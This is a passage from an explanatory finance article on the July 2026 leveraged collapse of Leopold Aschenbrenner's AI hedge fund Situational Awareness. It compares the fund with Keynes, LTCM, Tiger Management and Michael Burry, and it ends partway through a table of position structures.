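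Aschenbrenner had never managed money professionally, but within weeks he had raised a reported $225 million from the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross (Son 2026, *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, CNBC). The fund bought shares in chip and memory makers, data center operators and power suppliers, and shorted software companies that Aschenbrenner expected AI to displace.

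The fund gained 47% in the first half of 2025. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) reports later gains of 33% in the third quarter, 56% in the fourth and 439% in the first half of 2026. It also reports a 67% gain in the second quarter of 2025, so the fund must have lost about 12% in the first quarter.

Banks competed to lend to the fund. Some offered four to five times its capital, according to unnamed sources in *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*, a syndicated report published by NDTV. Barclays refused to take the fund on because too much of the fund's money was in one sector. At its peak, the fund had only eight employees, four of whom worked on investments, according to The Decoder.

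### The last week of July

On Friday, July 24, Aschenbrenner told clients about the 439% return and invited them to put in more money. Between that day and the following Tuesday, four stocks associated with the fund (Nebius, Bloom Energy, Sandisk and Core Scientific) fell 9% to 24%. The fund was selling shares to meet margin calls.

Other traders could see that someone was in trouble. According to 赵's *AI股神”崩盘记*, which summarises The Wall Street Journal's reconstruction, prime brokers send clients daily reports on what their hedge fund customers are doing as a group. In July these reports showed leverage in technology shares falling steadily. Short sellers guessed which fund was responsible and bet against its largest holdings, much as rivals do in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model of predatory trading. This account rests largely on unnamed sources and on the fund itself, which had a reason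 to blame them. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the fall short sellers caused.

By Wednesday, July 29, the fund was trying to sell part of its stake in the AI developer Anthropic, then still a private company. Anthropic had to approve any transfer, so the fund could offer the shares only to investors who already owned some. It approached several of them, offered a 10% discount and gave them 12 hours. These approaches spread the news that the fund needed cash. One of the investors, David Mann, concluded that nobody would rush to sell Anthropic shares at that moment unless they were desperate.

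The investment firms Greenoaks and Sequoia led a group that agreed to buy $3.5 billion of the Anthropic stake. Meanwhile, Aschenbrenner was negotiating with two much larger hedge fund firms, Citadel and Millennium, over the listed shares. A Citadel executive had contacted the fund on Tuesday, and Citadel's founder, Ken Griffin, joined the talks from London. The fund and Citadel signed a deal at about 9:10 on Thursday morning, 20 minutes before the US market opened. Aschenbrenner then withdrew from the Anthropic sale, which infuriated some of the buyers.

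Citadel paid more than 10% below the market price, according to Journal reporting cited in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026). The portfolio was worth about $16 billion, according to *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉* (张). If that was its market value, the discount alone cost the fund at least $1.6 billion.

*Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reports that Citadel bought only the shares the fund had financed with borrowed money, and that the fund kept the rest. According to some later reports, Citadel bought all of the fund's listed shares. Either way, the fund repaid its lenders and kept its stakes in private companies, including its entire Anthropic stake, then worth about $5 billion.

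The shares the fund had owned rose as soon as the news came out. Sosnick (2026), in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, called this an understandable reaction to the disappearance of a forced seller. CNBC's Faber (2026) reported in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* that four of the fund's largest earlier holdings were each down more than 35% for July as of that Thursday morning. Two of them, Micron and Nebius, finished the month down 29% and 31%. Micron therefore gained at least 9% and Nebius at least 6% in the two trading days after the fund gave up its shares.

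Aschenbrenner wrote to clients again that day. In the letter, which Reuters' Sen and Saini (2026) saw, he reported the 67% loss and said that the fund had removed all its leverage. "We came closer to permanent capital impairment than is acceptable to us," he wrote. He compared the episode to a bank run, in which signs of weakness make a bank weaker.

### How both sides of the portfolio lost money

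Owning some shares and shorting others usually gives a fund some protection, because the short positions gain when the whole market falls. In July, the fund's AI hardware shares fell while the software shares it had shorted, including Adobe, AppLovin and Figma, rose. Chip shares had their worst month since 2002, according to Roytburg.

A hypothetical fund with $100 of equity owns $300 of hardware shares and has shorted $100 of software shares, so its positions total four times its equity. If hardware falls 20% and software rises 7%, the fund loses $60 on hardware and $7 on software, or 67% of its equity. If software also fell 20%, the short positions would earn $20 and reduce the loss to 40%.

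After losing 67%, the made-up fund has $33 of equity left. It still holds $240 of hardware shares and owes software shares worth $107, so its positions are now more than ten times its equity. To get back to four times, it has to close 62% of them. Selling hardware shares pushes their prices down and buying back software shares pushes theirs up, so the fund loses more on its remaining positions.

The real fund was also highly concentrated. Its US regulatory filing for the end of June listed $5.7 billion of Sandisk and $5.6 billion of Micron, both memory-chip makers. Together they made up more than 56% of the holdings listed. Sandisk fell 47% in July and Micron fell 29%. Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, fell 32%, and the chip manufacturer TSMC fell 15%.

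The reported returns are consistent with one another. An investor who started 2026 with $100 in the fund had $539 at the end of June. A 67% loss in July reduced that to about $178, which matches the gain of about 80% for the year that Aschenbrenner reported. The third-quarter loss was 65%, which leaves $189, in line with the 88.5% gain to September that he later reported. The fund therefore gained roughly 6% in August and September combined. It would need to gain another 186% to return to its June level.

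These figures also show that the whole fund lost 67%. CTech applied that number to the $16 billion portfolio of listed shares alone, but one of Son's sources said listed shares made up about two-thirds of the fund's holdings shortly before the sale. If only those shares had lost 67%, the whole fund would have lost about 45% and would still have been up nearly 200% for the year.

### How large and how leveraged was it?

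Reports of the fund's size vary more than fourfold, partly because they describe different dates and partly because they count different things.

| Reported size | Source | What it may be counting |
|---|---|---|
| $45 billion in early July | Son | Clients' equity at the peak, possibly with some borrowed money |
| "Well over $20 billion" | Zuckerman and colleagues | Assets under management, perhaps from an earlier date |
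| $24 billion on July 30 | Faber | Perhaps everything the fund still held just before the sale |
| About $16 billion | 张 | The listed positions that Citadel took over |
| About $10 billion after the sale | Roytburg | What was left once the lenders had been repaid |

The $24 billion figure is consistent with the others. If $16 billion of listed positions made up two-thirds of the holdings, the total was $24 billion.

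The often-quoted loss of $35 billion, which The Free Press says occurred over two weeks, is the difference between $45 billion and $10 billion. But a 67% loss on $45 billion would be only about $30 billion, leaving about $15 billion. 赵 gives both loss figures and puts the fund at between $10 billion and $15 billion after the sale.

The trading firm Jane Street, one of the fund's investors, lost about $15 billion in July, most of it reportedly through the fund. It told lenders about the loss while refinancing its debt, according to Fortune (2026). Such a large loss by one investor is easier to explain if the fund's equity was closer to $45 billion than to $20 billion.

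Reports of its leverage differ too. Roytburg wrote that the fund borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital, which is leverage of 4x to 5x. Son reported leverage of "as much as 400%", which could mean 5x if the figure counts only the borrowing, or 4x if it also counts the fund's own capital. The offers to lend four to five times the fund's capital would have allowed 5x to 6x, but there is no evidence that it borrowed that much.

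None of these ratios can apply to the whole fund if its equity was $45 billion. At 4x, it would have had $180 billion of assets, but its June filing listed only about $20 billion. The filing left out short positions and foreign-listed shares such as those of the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, but these are unlikely to have been worth another $160 billion. If the $45 billion instead included borrowed money, leverage of 4x would mean equity of about $11 billion. After a 67% loss, less than $4 billion would have remained, less than the value of the Anthropic stake alone.

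The price falls also suggest lower leverage. Most of the main holdings fell by around 30%, more than enough to wipe out a fund with 4x leverage across all its assets. A fund that loses 67% when its assets fall 30% has implied average leverage of about 2.2x. The higher ratios may have applied only to the part of the portfolio that the banks financed. According to 赵, the fund had also bought customised options, and the ratios may have counted the full value of the underlying shares. Or the fund may have started the month at 4x and sold quickly as prices fell.

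The filing explains little of the loss. An investor who held the fund's June stakes in Sandisk and Micron throughout July would have lost about $4.3 billion on them, a seventh of a $30 billion loss. Most of the loss must have come from other positions, including ones not in the filing, or from shares the fund bought in July.

### Rebuilding without debt

In August, the SEC subpoenaed large banks for information about the fund's trading, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026). The article notes that such inquiries can end without any action. The fund said that it would cooperate and that regulators could be expected to examine any prominent fund with large gains or losses. *周末两条刷屏内容都关于Anthropic，人类工作终结* (虎嗅网, 2026) names the banks as Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America,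 and cites reports that nobody had been accused of wrongdoing.

The fund returned to the stock market in September. By the end of the month, it owned more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing power, and about $90 million of shares in four other companies. It also held call options on Nebius, Sandisk, Bloom Energy and a fund of memory-chip shares, as Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reported from the fund's filing. Separately, it invested $400 million in the start-up Source Foundry.

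SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October. The filing shows only what the fund held on September 30, so it may have sold some or all of its shares before the fall. If it kept them all, it lost about $255 million that month, or roughly 2.5% of a $10 billion fund.

Aschenbrenner's next letter to clients, dated November 24, reported the third-quarter loss and the gain for the year to September, but those figures exclude the autumn crash in AI shares. About 70% of the portfolio was in listed shares after Anthropic went public, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. The fund's results since October therefore probably depend more on Anthropic's share price than on the chip and data center shares that nearly ruined it.

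The fund has stopped borrowing and short selling, is not accepting new money for now and is looking for a chief risk officer. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Aschenbrenner expects to short shares again one day and may borrow again, but at lower levels. He promised clients "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never."

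His forecasts did not become more cautious after July. In the letter, he predicts that AI will be doing 95% of Anthropic's research and development by November 2027, and that full superintelligence will arrive in 2028. He concedes that he assumed the curve behind the first prediction rather than fitting it to data, according to 凤凰网's *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026).

In the letter, Aschenbrenner also forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will together have annualized revenue of more than $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic's was $81 billion in October, and OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, so the total would have to grow more than sevenfold in about a year. Professional investors generally expect Anthropic to reach between $120 billion and $200 billion. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) says the letter sums up how far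 Silicon Valley and Wall Street have diverged.

### How accurate the essay was

The essay's predictions about technology and infrastructure have been largely accurate. In a New Yorker passage quoted by Varun, Stephen Witt listed four that had come true by November 2026: spending on AI infrastructure rivalled the US defense budget, Chinese spies targeted AI companies, traditional software firms struggled, and AI outperformed people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. According to Stock Alarm, the prediction of one-gigawatt data centers by 2026 also came true.

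AI revenue grew almost as fast as the essay suggested it could. The essay's figure was $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and by Todd's count OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that rate by July.

In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Dubach (2026) checked the essay's predictions in May 2026 and counted eight correct ones about technology and infrastructure and eight wrong ones about politics and the economy. He concluded that forecasting with a detailed, dated story works for steady trends, such as computing power and total investment, but fails for elections and government decisions.

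His count is somewhat generous to the essay. One of the eight successes concerns the export of advanced chips to the Persian Gulf, which Aschenbrenner had argued against. The essay identified an important issue, but the US government authorised the sale of 70,000 chips anyway, as Dubach describes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. The essay also expected freely downloadable AI models to fall far behind the leading ones, but they have stayed only months behind.

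The deadline for the central forecast, AGI by the end of 2027, is still a year away. The November letter gives almost the same schedule, with AI researchers that outperform people by the end of 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. When the margin calls came, the fund's manager had been right in most of his technology forecasts that could be checked, and the deadline for his main forecast was 17 months away.

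### What went wrong?

The most common explanation is that Aschenbrenner was right about AI but borrowed too much. Jerry Diao, who runs a coaching firm for people in finance, told CNBC, "Maybe his views on AI are correct in the long run," but added that investors in listed shares also had to be prepared for the short term. According to 虎嗅网, Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor known for his work on valuation, wrote in August that the problem was that conviction had led the fund to take positions that were too large. Brown had pointed to the same mistake using a Kelly calculation.

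The Anthropic stake is good evidence for this view. Aschenbrenner bought it in early 2025 because of the same forecast, and by November its value had risen about 14.8-fold, according to 凤凰网. The stake had no daily market price that could trigger a margin call. The fund still owned it in August, while Citadel owned the shares that the fund had bought with borrowed money. But the debt endangered the stake too, since the fund came within hours of selling $3.5 billion of it at a discount to pay its lenders.

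More patient lenders might only have postponed the collapse. Nebius fell 35% in October, and the main chip index lost more than 10% in both October and November. A fund that had got through July and stayed at 4x would probably have failed in the autumn.

Others could argue that Aschenbrenner was wrong about which companies would gain from AI. Hardware shares fell and software shares rose in July even though AI was advancing quickly. He now expects Nvidia to lose its advantage over competitors, and he favours Anthropic because he thinks the leading AI developers will be able to set prices.

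July's prices are weak evidence for this because the fund's own trades moved them. It was selling hardware shares and buying software shares to close its short positions, while rivals were betting against its holdings. The bet on hardware over software had also been profitable for two years. The autumn crash is better evidence against the hardware shares, since the fund was no longer a forced seller, but investors were also reacting to politics, interest rates and accounting, as well as to doubts about who would profit from AI. Aschenbrenner has not abandoned hardware, since memory chips remain one of his three main bets.

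The fund may instead have been a gamble that happened to make money for its early clients. John Pfeffer, one of them, said the clients all knew it was an aggressive bet and would swing wildly. The next table uses the reported returns to estimate what $100 became, depending on when a client invested, ignoring differences in fees between clients.

| Date of investment | Value at the end of June 2026 | Value at the end of September 2026 |
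|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $1,640 | $575 |
| Start of October 2025 | $841 | $294 |
| Start of 2026 | $539 | $189 |
| End of May 2026 | $146 | $51 |
| End of June 2026 | $100 | $35 |

The earliest clients in the table still had almost six times their original investment after the crash. Their return doesn't show that the risk was sensible, because the fund survived only by finding a buyer 20 minutes before the market opened. If the fund had failed, the date when each client invested would have made much less difference.

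The 88.5% gain is also a poor measure of how the clients did as a group. Anyone who joined while the fund's gain for the year was above 88.5% had lost money by the end of September, and much of the money may have arrived late. The fund managed about $1.5 billion in October 2025, according to Goldman (2025), who profiled Aschenbrenner for Fortune. At the reported returns, that would have grown to about $12.6 billion by the end of June. If the fund had $45 billion of equity at its peak, the other $32 billion came from later deposits and the gains on them. Depending on when those deposits arrived, the clients may have lost money overall even though the fund reported a large gain for the year.

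## Earlier funds that were right too soon

Other investors before Aschenbrenner had come close to ruin while their forecasts were coming true. In 1920, John Maynard Keynes lost all his trading money betting against currencies that later fell, as he had expected. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management needed a rescue in 1998, and its rescuers later made a profit on its positions. Julian Robertson refused to buy expensive technology stocks and closed his firm, Tiger Management, in the month they peaked. Michael Burry nearly had to liquidate his fund months before the mortgage crash he had bet on.

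### Keynes and the European currencies

Keynes began trading currencies in August 1919, the year he published *The Economic Consequences of the Peace*, which was deeply pessimistic about Europe's economies. He bet against the French franc, the German mark and the Italian lira with forward contracts, which are agreements to exchange currencies later at a price fixed now. In *If You're So Smart*, Accominotti and Chambers (2015) reconstructed his record from 354 trades in ledgers at King's College, Cambridge. They assume he had to put up about 20% of the value of his positions, which is 5x leverage.

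All three currencies rose against the pound in April and May 1920. In May, Keynes lost £20,806, more than ten times his annual income. His broker could have stopped him from trading but chose not to apply its rules strictly. Keynes started again with £5,000 of borrowed money. Morrison, in *Speculative consequences of the peace*, names the financier Ernest Cassel as the lender. Keynes made the same bets again, the currencies fell, and by the time he stopped in May 1927 he was £11,456 ahead.

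Keynes correctly forecast the German mark's collapse but missed its biggest fall. In September 1919, he wrote that some political event in Germany would make foreign holders of the mark "unload wildly". Hyperinflation made the mark worthless in 1923, but Keynes had closed his position in July 1921 because he could no longer trade the currency. Accominotti and Chambers think he probably had to close some of his bets against the mark because the other side might not pay and Germany was about to restrict currency trading.

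In March 1933, Keynes first bet that France and the Netherlands would have to devalue their currencies. By the end of August 1936, these positions had lost £5,990. Both countries devalued the following month, and he ended the decade's trading £8,164 ahead. He had again been years too early, but this time the loss was only about 4% of his average wealth in that decade, so he could easily wait.

Keynes had some skill at forecasting currencies. In the 1920s, 62.5% of his trades made money. Excluding the mark, the currencies he bet against more heavily fell by an average of 19% over the next 12 months. But an investor who mechanically bought the currencies with the highest interest rates and sold those with the lowest would have earned more for the same risk. After trading costs, that rule's average yearly return was 0.85 times its volatility. The ratio for Keynes was between 0.21 and 0.47, depending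 on how much capital he had behind his trades.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), whose partners included the Nobel laureates Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, looked for similar securities with different prices and bet that the prices would converge. This meant it did not need to predict where markets were going. For example, Royal Dutch and Shell were separate companies that shared the profits of one oil group in fixed proportions. In 1997, Royal Dutch shares cost 8% to 10% more than those proportions justified, so LTCM shorted them and bought Shell.

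Most of these price gaps were small, so LTCM borrowed heavily to make trading on them worthwhile. In 1998, it held about $125 billion of assets with less than $5 billion of equity, so a 4% loss on the assets was enough to wipe it out.

Russia defaulted on its debt that August, and investors worldwide rushed into the safest securities. Pirrong describes how LTCM's supposedly unrelated trades then lost money together, and how the fund was so large that its own sales pushed prices further against it. By late September it had lost about 90% of its equity. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the fund's main trading partners together, and 14 of them put in about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund.

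The rescuers sold the positions gradually. By the time the fund closed in early 2000, they had recovered their money and made a modest profit. That suggests many of the price gaps had narrowed, but LTCM had lost more than $4 billion, far more than the rescuers gained. Some gaps took much longer to close. The one between Royal Dutch and Shell had widened to around 20% by autumn 1998 and disappeared only when the companies merged in 2005. LTCM was therefore right about some of its trades, but even with patient lenders it would probably not have recovered most of its money within two years.

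### Tiger and the technology bubble

Robertson's firm, Tiger Management, looked for shares that were cheap compared with a company's business. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) found that Tiger sold virtually all its technology stocks in 1999. The paper defined these as the fifth of Nasdaq stocks with the highest prices relative to sales. From the end of September 1999 to February 2000, this group almost doubled in price.

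Tiger's clients grew impatient. In October 1999, the firm extended the redemption period, which determines how long clients must wait to withdraw money, from three months to six. Even so, clients withdrew about 25% of the assets of the firm's Jaguar fund in the last quarter of the year. Robertson announced in March 2000 that he would liquidate, just as technology stocks began to fall. By the end of the year, those stocks had lost more than half of their gains from the previous two years.

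This closely resembles Shleifer and Vishny's model, in which clients withdraw money just as the opportunity improves. But Tiger had problems besides avoiding technology stocks. It lost about $2 billion on the Japanese yen in October 1998, and it owned a large stake in US Airways, whose shares did badly. Omega Advisors, another large hedge fund manager with few technology stocks, stayed open to clients until 2018.

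The managers of George Soros's funds also thought technology stocks were too expensive, and their investment chief, Stanley Druckenmiller, later admitted that they had predicted the crash too early. In the third quarter of 1999, they raised the share of technology stocks in their portfolio from less than 20% to about 60%. Soros's Quantum Fund gained from the final rise and attracted new money. It still held many technology stocks when prices fell, and clients then withdrew money, but the firm survived.

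### What hedge funds generally did

Most large hedge funds behaved more like Soros than like Robertson. Brunnermeier and Nagel studied 53 managers from 1998 to 2000 using their 13F filings, the quarterly US disclosures of large managers' shareholdings. The table shows technology stocks' share of the managers' combined portfolio and of the whole US market.

| Date | Hedge funds | Whole market |
|---|---|---|
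| June 1999 | 16% | 14% |
| September 1999 | 29% | 17% |
| March 2000 | 31% | 21% |

These filings leave out short sales, so the funds could have been betting against technology stocks at the same time. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked for this in the funds' monthly returns. If the funds had been short technology stocks overall, they would have tended to lose money when those stocks beat the market. Instead, the five largest managers' funds gained an extra 0.17 percentage points on average for each point by which technology stocks beat the market. Funds that specialised in short selling began to target technology only after July 1999, and they held 0.3% of all hedge fund assets.

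The managers' trades suggest that they recognized the bubble. On average, they held 0.54% of a technology company's shares one quarter before its price peaked, and 0.40% by the end of the quarter in which it peaked. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings would have beaten similar stocks by 4.5 percentage points in the next quarter. Their holdings outside technology did no better than average. The study covers only 12 quarters, though, and Brunnermeier and Nagel acknowledge that it is hard to tell skill from luck over such a short time.

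Griffin, Harris and colleagues (2011) found that hedge funds bought technology stocks more aggressively than other institutions until March 2000. When prices began to fall, institutions sold and individuals bought even faster than before. This fits Abreu and Brunnermeier's theory that informed traders hold an overpriced asset until they expect others to sell. For many professionals who recognised the bubble, joining in and selling some of the stocks in time was probably more profitable than betting against it early.

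### Burry's bet against subprime mortgages

In *Transcript of Michael Burry’s talk, “Missteps to Mayhem”* (2011), Burry explains why he expected a housing crisis to start no later than 2007. Many recent mortgages had low introductory interest rates that would expire by then, and he thought lenders had made borrowing as easy as they could. House prices would have to fall once lending tightened, and borrowers who could not refinance would default.

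Michael Burry's fund, Scion Capital, bet against subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit) using credit default swaps, which work like insurance. The buyer pays a regular premium to a bank, which pays out if a bond suffers losses. Burry made his first trades in mid-2005 and eventually held swaps on about $1.8 billion of subprime mortgage bonds and $6.6 billion of corporate debt. He also tried to raise a separate fund for the mortgage bet, but his clients were sceptical and it never opened.

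By early 2006, house prices had started to fall and record numbers of recent borrowers were missing payments. Yet the insurance became cheaper during 2006, because so many investors wanted to sell it and earn the premiums. Scion's contracts therefore lost market value while the forecast was coming true. The banks that had sold Scion the insurance also set its value each day, and Burry fought with them over prices he considered absurd.

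Scion's clients had agreed to leave their money in for at least a year, but by 2006 many were demanding it back. Burry moved the mortgage contracts into a side pocket, a separate account from which clients cannot withdraw until the fund sells its holdings. Some clients threatened to sue. He laid off staff and considered liquidating the fund in December 2006. Instead, he sold billions of dollars' worth of the corporate insurance, in many cases for less than a tenth of a cent per dollar insured. He estimates that these sales cost the fund billions in later gains.

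The price of mortgage insurance began to rise steeply in late June 2007. A US Senate investigation later found emails from that year in which a Goldman Sachs executive proposed to "start killing the shorts" by driving down the price of the insurance. According to Burry, Goldman was trying to buy the same insurance, so a lower price would have helped it. Scion lost about 18% in 2006, but its clients earned about 489% after fees over the life of the fund, according to HoldLens' *Michael Burry's Big Short*. That figure includes several good years before the mortgage bet.

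### What it cost to bet against subprime

*Toil and Trouble, Don't Get Burned Shorting Bubbles* (Brown and Dewey, 2022) argues that betting against subprime was much riskier than people now remember. Brown and Dewey spoke to investors who had recognised the bubble but decided not to buy insurance that would pay out in a crash. One reason was that they might have to pay high premiums for years before the crash came. The insurance contracts were also hard to sell, according to *Lessons in betting against bubbles from the Big Short* (Buttonwood, The Economist, 2021).

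An investor could also be right about the mortgages and never collect. In a passage quoted in Moontower Meta's *Bubbles*, Brown and Dewey call the bet "a Goldilocks trade". Enough borrowers had to default for the insurance to pay out, but not so many that the banks selling it collapsed. The government also had to refrain from rescuing the borrowers. Burry clearly took the danger of a bank collapse seriously, since he refused to buy insurance from Lehman Brothers or Bear Stearns.

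Some economists think the investors who bought the insurance were mostly lucky. In the Atlanta Fed's *Part 2* (2010), Paul Willen, an economist at the Boston Fed, examined a report that Lehman's analysts wrote in August 2005. The analysts estimated that if house prices fell 5% a year for three years, losses on the mortgages would reach 17%, enough to wipe out almost every bond without the top credit rating. But they gave this only a 5% chance, and they gave an 80% chance that prices would keep rising by at least 5% a year. House prices then fell about twice as fast as in the analysts' worst case.

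Suppose insuring $100 of bonds costs $2 a year for three years and pays $100 if house prices collapse. At Lehman's 5% probability of a collapse, the buyer spends $6 to receive $5 on average, but at 20% the average rises to $20. So the bet was attractive only to someone who thought a collapse was more likely than Lehman did. Willen argues that Burry's main research, reading the documents for hundreds of mortgage bonds, gave him no special insight into house prices.

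Burry thought house prices depended on ever-easier lending, and the documents showed how easy it had become. He gave his account four years after the crash, when he could easily emphasise the parts that had come true, but his purchases in 2005 are good evidence that he believed it then. Even so, one crash is not enough to tell whether 5% or 50% was the better estimate of its probability in 2005.

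Several investors made more money with less trouble. John Paulson, who started the main part of his bet a year after Burry, made $20 billion for himself and his clients, according to *Long and the short of it* (Kaissar, 2021). The hedge fund firm Magnetar reportedly bought the riskiest slices of mortgage investments, which paid double-digit returns, and used that income to buy insurance on the supposedly safe slices. David Tepper bought bank shares after the crash, near the bottom, and his fund returned 120% in 2009. Brown and Dewey conclude that buying after the crisis was at least as good a trade as betting on it beforehand.

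### Early bets against AI shares

By 2025 Burry was betting against AI shares through his second firm, Scion Asset Management. In Fortune's *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent* (2025), he compares the chipmaker to Cisco, whose shares took 25 years to recover from the dot-com crash. Scion disclosed put options on Nvidia in early 2025, and on both Nvidia and the software company Palantir that autumn. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told CNBC that Burry was betting against "the ones making all the money" (Fortune, 2025).

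Burry said he had paid about $9.2 million for the Palantir bet, which was the most he could lose. Press reports put the bet at $912 million because 13F filings list an option at the value of all the shares it covers.

In late 2025, Burry closed the firm to outside money, telling clients that his view of share values had been out of step with the market for some time. He handed what remained to a colleague, Phil Clifton, according to Law Street Media's *The Big Short Goes Long*. Without clients, Burry no longer risked a revolt like the one in 2006.

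Burry's results were mixed in February 2026. *Here's How Michael Burry's Shorts Are Doing So Far in 2026* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that his Palantir bet was up 35% and that his Oracle short was profitable because the shares had fallen 51% from their peak the previous autumn. But he was losing money on Nvidia puts that let him sell at $110 until December 2027. By August, he had also shorted Nebius at $211.77 and bought more puts on Nvidia and Palantir, according to SentiSense's *Michael Burry Warns Market Calm May Signal Trouble Ahead*.

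The autumn crash probably helped most of these bets, if he still held them. Nebius lost at least half its value, so his short position would have been profitable unless the price had doubled before the crash. Nvidia fell about 40%, which would have taken its price below $110 only if it had started below about $183. The puts would have gained value even before the price reached $110. Some of them expire in December 2026, so a fall after that would not help them.

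Investors who simply shorted AI shares early did much worse. The main chip index more than doubled between the end of 2025 and its peak on June 22, 2026. Someone with $100 who shorted $100 of the index at the end of 2025 would have lost about $106 by the peak, more than they had, and would have faced a margin call much sooner. Even if the broker had let them keep the position open through the peak, they would still have been down $32 on December 4, after the crash. Someone who made the same bet on June 22 would have gained $36 by December 4.

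### Who survived, and why

| | Keynes in 1920 | LTCM | Tiger | Scion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | European currencies would fall | Prices of similar securities would converge | Technology stocks were far too expensive | Mortgage bonds would fail from 2007 |
| When the investor acted | From August 1919 | From 1994 | Sold technology stocks in 1999 | From mid-2005 |
| Leverage | About 5x | Over 25x | Not the main problem | $8.4 billion of debt insured in return for premiums |
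| Who could demand money | Broker | Lenders and trading partners | Clients | Clients, and banks if the insurance lost value |
| Worst loss | All his trading money | About 90% | About 19% in 1999, and more in early 2000 | About 18% in 2006 |
| When the forecast came true | Over the next few years | Partly by 2000 | From March 2000 | From mid-2007 |
| Who profited | Keynes, modestly | The firms that rescued it | Funds that rode the bubble and sold in time | Scion's clients, Paulson and later buyers |

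Survival depended more on whether anyone could withdraw money at the worst moment than on the size of the loss. Keynes lost everything and carried on, while Tiger closed after a much smaller loss. Burry could refuse his clients' withdrawals, and he had other positions to sell. Keynes had no such protection, and survived because his broker was lenient and a rich acquaintance lent him money.

The hedge fund firm Citadel, which bought the Situational Awareness fund's shares in 2026, saw its two largest funds lose about half their value in 2008. Brown writes that it survived largely because its clients could not withdraw their money. Tiger's longer redemption period only slowed withdrawals. Restrictions on client withdrawals would not have saved LTCM either, because its main danger came from its lenders and trading partners.

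The cost of waiting also mattered. Burry knew his premiums in advance, and Keynes's losses in the 1930s were small compared with his wealth. LTCM's losses had no such limit, and they grew as other traders learned what it had to sell. Soros's managers survived by dropping a losing bet, even though its premise was correct.

Scion's clients had good reason to be angry in 2006, because they could not yet know that Burry was right. If house prices had kept rising, they would have spent years paying premiums on worthless insurance.

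### The funds nobody remembers

These four cases are famous because brilliant people failed, or nearly failed, in dramatic circumstances. Most funds that make an unusual forecast and turn out to be wrong close with little publicity, so the famous cases make failing funds seem to be right far more often than they are.

Suppose that 1,000 funds each bet on an unusual forecast, and 100 of the forecasts are correct. If half of the funds with correct forecasts run out of money before they are proved right, and 80% of those with wrong forecasts also close, 770 funds fail. Only 50 of them, or about one in 15, had correct forecasts. A manager who is losing money and compares their position to Burry's in 2006 therefore probably has a wrong forecast.

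Brunnermeier and Nagel largely avoided survivorship bias by choosing their managers from lists published before 1998, so funds that later failed stayed in the sample. Their evidence on how investors behave in a bubble is therefore stronger than the story of Tiger alone. But they studied only one bubble, and their data do not show how many funds failed while holding a correct forecast.

Investors who were right once are not always right again. In September 2021, Kaissar noted that Burry, Paulson and David Einhorn, who had all profited from the 2008 crisis, were predicting new crashes. Burry was betting against the ARK Innovation fund, which held highly valued technology stocks and lost about two thirds of its value in 2022. Paulson predicted that cryptocurrencies would "go to zero", but they have not.

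The judgment that an investor was right too soon can also depend on when it is made. A few weeks after the Situational Awareness fund's forced sale, Grossman wrote in *Risk Management* that many of its former holdings had rebounded and that the fund might have escaped if it had held on a little longer. That looked much less likely after the autumn crash.

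## Ways to hold a position until the forecast comes true

Burry survived because he could refuse his clients' withdrawals. Other investors can protect themselves in a similar way by choosing, in advance, a position that nobody can force them to close. Brown thinks the structure of a trade (its size, running costs, time horizon and leverage) matters more than being right. But every structure that makes waiting safer has drawbacks, some of them large.

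### One price path

Suppose a $100 share falls to $50 in the first year and reaches $300 at the end of the third year. Several investors each put in one dollar, and none pays interest.

An investor who puts $1 into the shares without borrowing has 50 cents after the first year and $3 at the end. With 1.5x leverage, the investor borrows 50 cents and buys $1.50 of shares. These fall to 75 cents, leaving 25 cents of equity, a third of the shares' value. A lender that requires 25% equity would not force a sale, and the investor would end up with $4.50 of shares, or $4 after repaying the loan. A lender that requires 40% equity would start selling when the share price fell to about $56.

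At 2x leverage, an investor with $1 borrows another $1 and buys $2 of shares. When the share price halves, the shares are worth only the $1 owed, so the lender takes everything. An investor who instead buys 50 cents of shares and keeps 50 cents in cash can hold on through the fall. If the price then rises to three times its starting level, that investor has $1.50 of shares and 50 cents in cash, or $2 in total.

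Another investor keeps 80 cents in cash and spends 20 cents on at-the-money call options, which give the right to buy the share at its current price of $100. If the calls last one year, they expire worthless because the share is then at $50, and the investor has only the 80 cents left. If they last three years, each costs about $40 under the Black-Scholes formula with 60% volatility. Each call pays $200 at expiry, five times its cost, so the 20 cents becomes $1 and the investor has $1.80.

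The table adds other structures. The last column shows the result if the forecast gain never comes and the share only recovers from $50 to $100.

| What the investor does with $1 | After year one | After year three, at $300 | After year three, at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys shares without borrowing | 0.50 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Borrows at 1.5x, and the lender holds off | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Borrows at 2x with a margin loan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
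| Borrows at 2x with a three-year loan that nobody can call early | 0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
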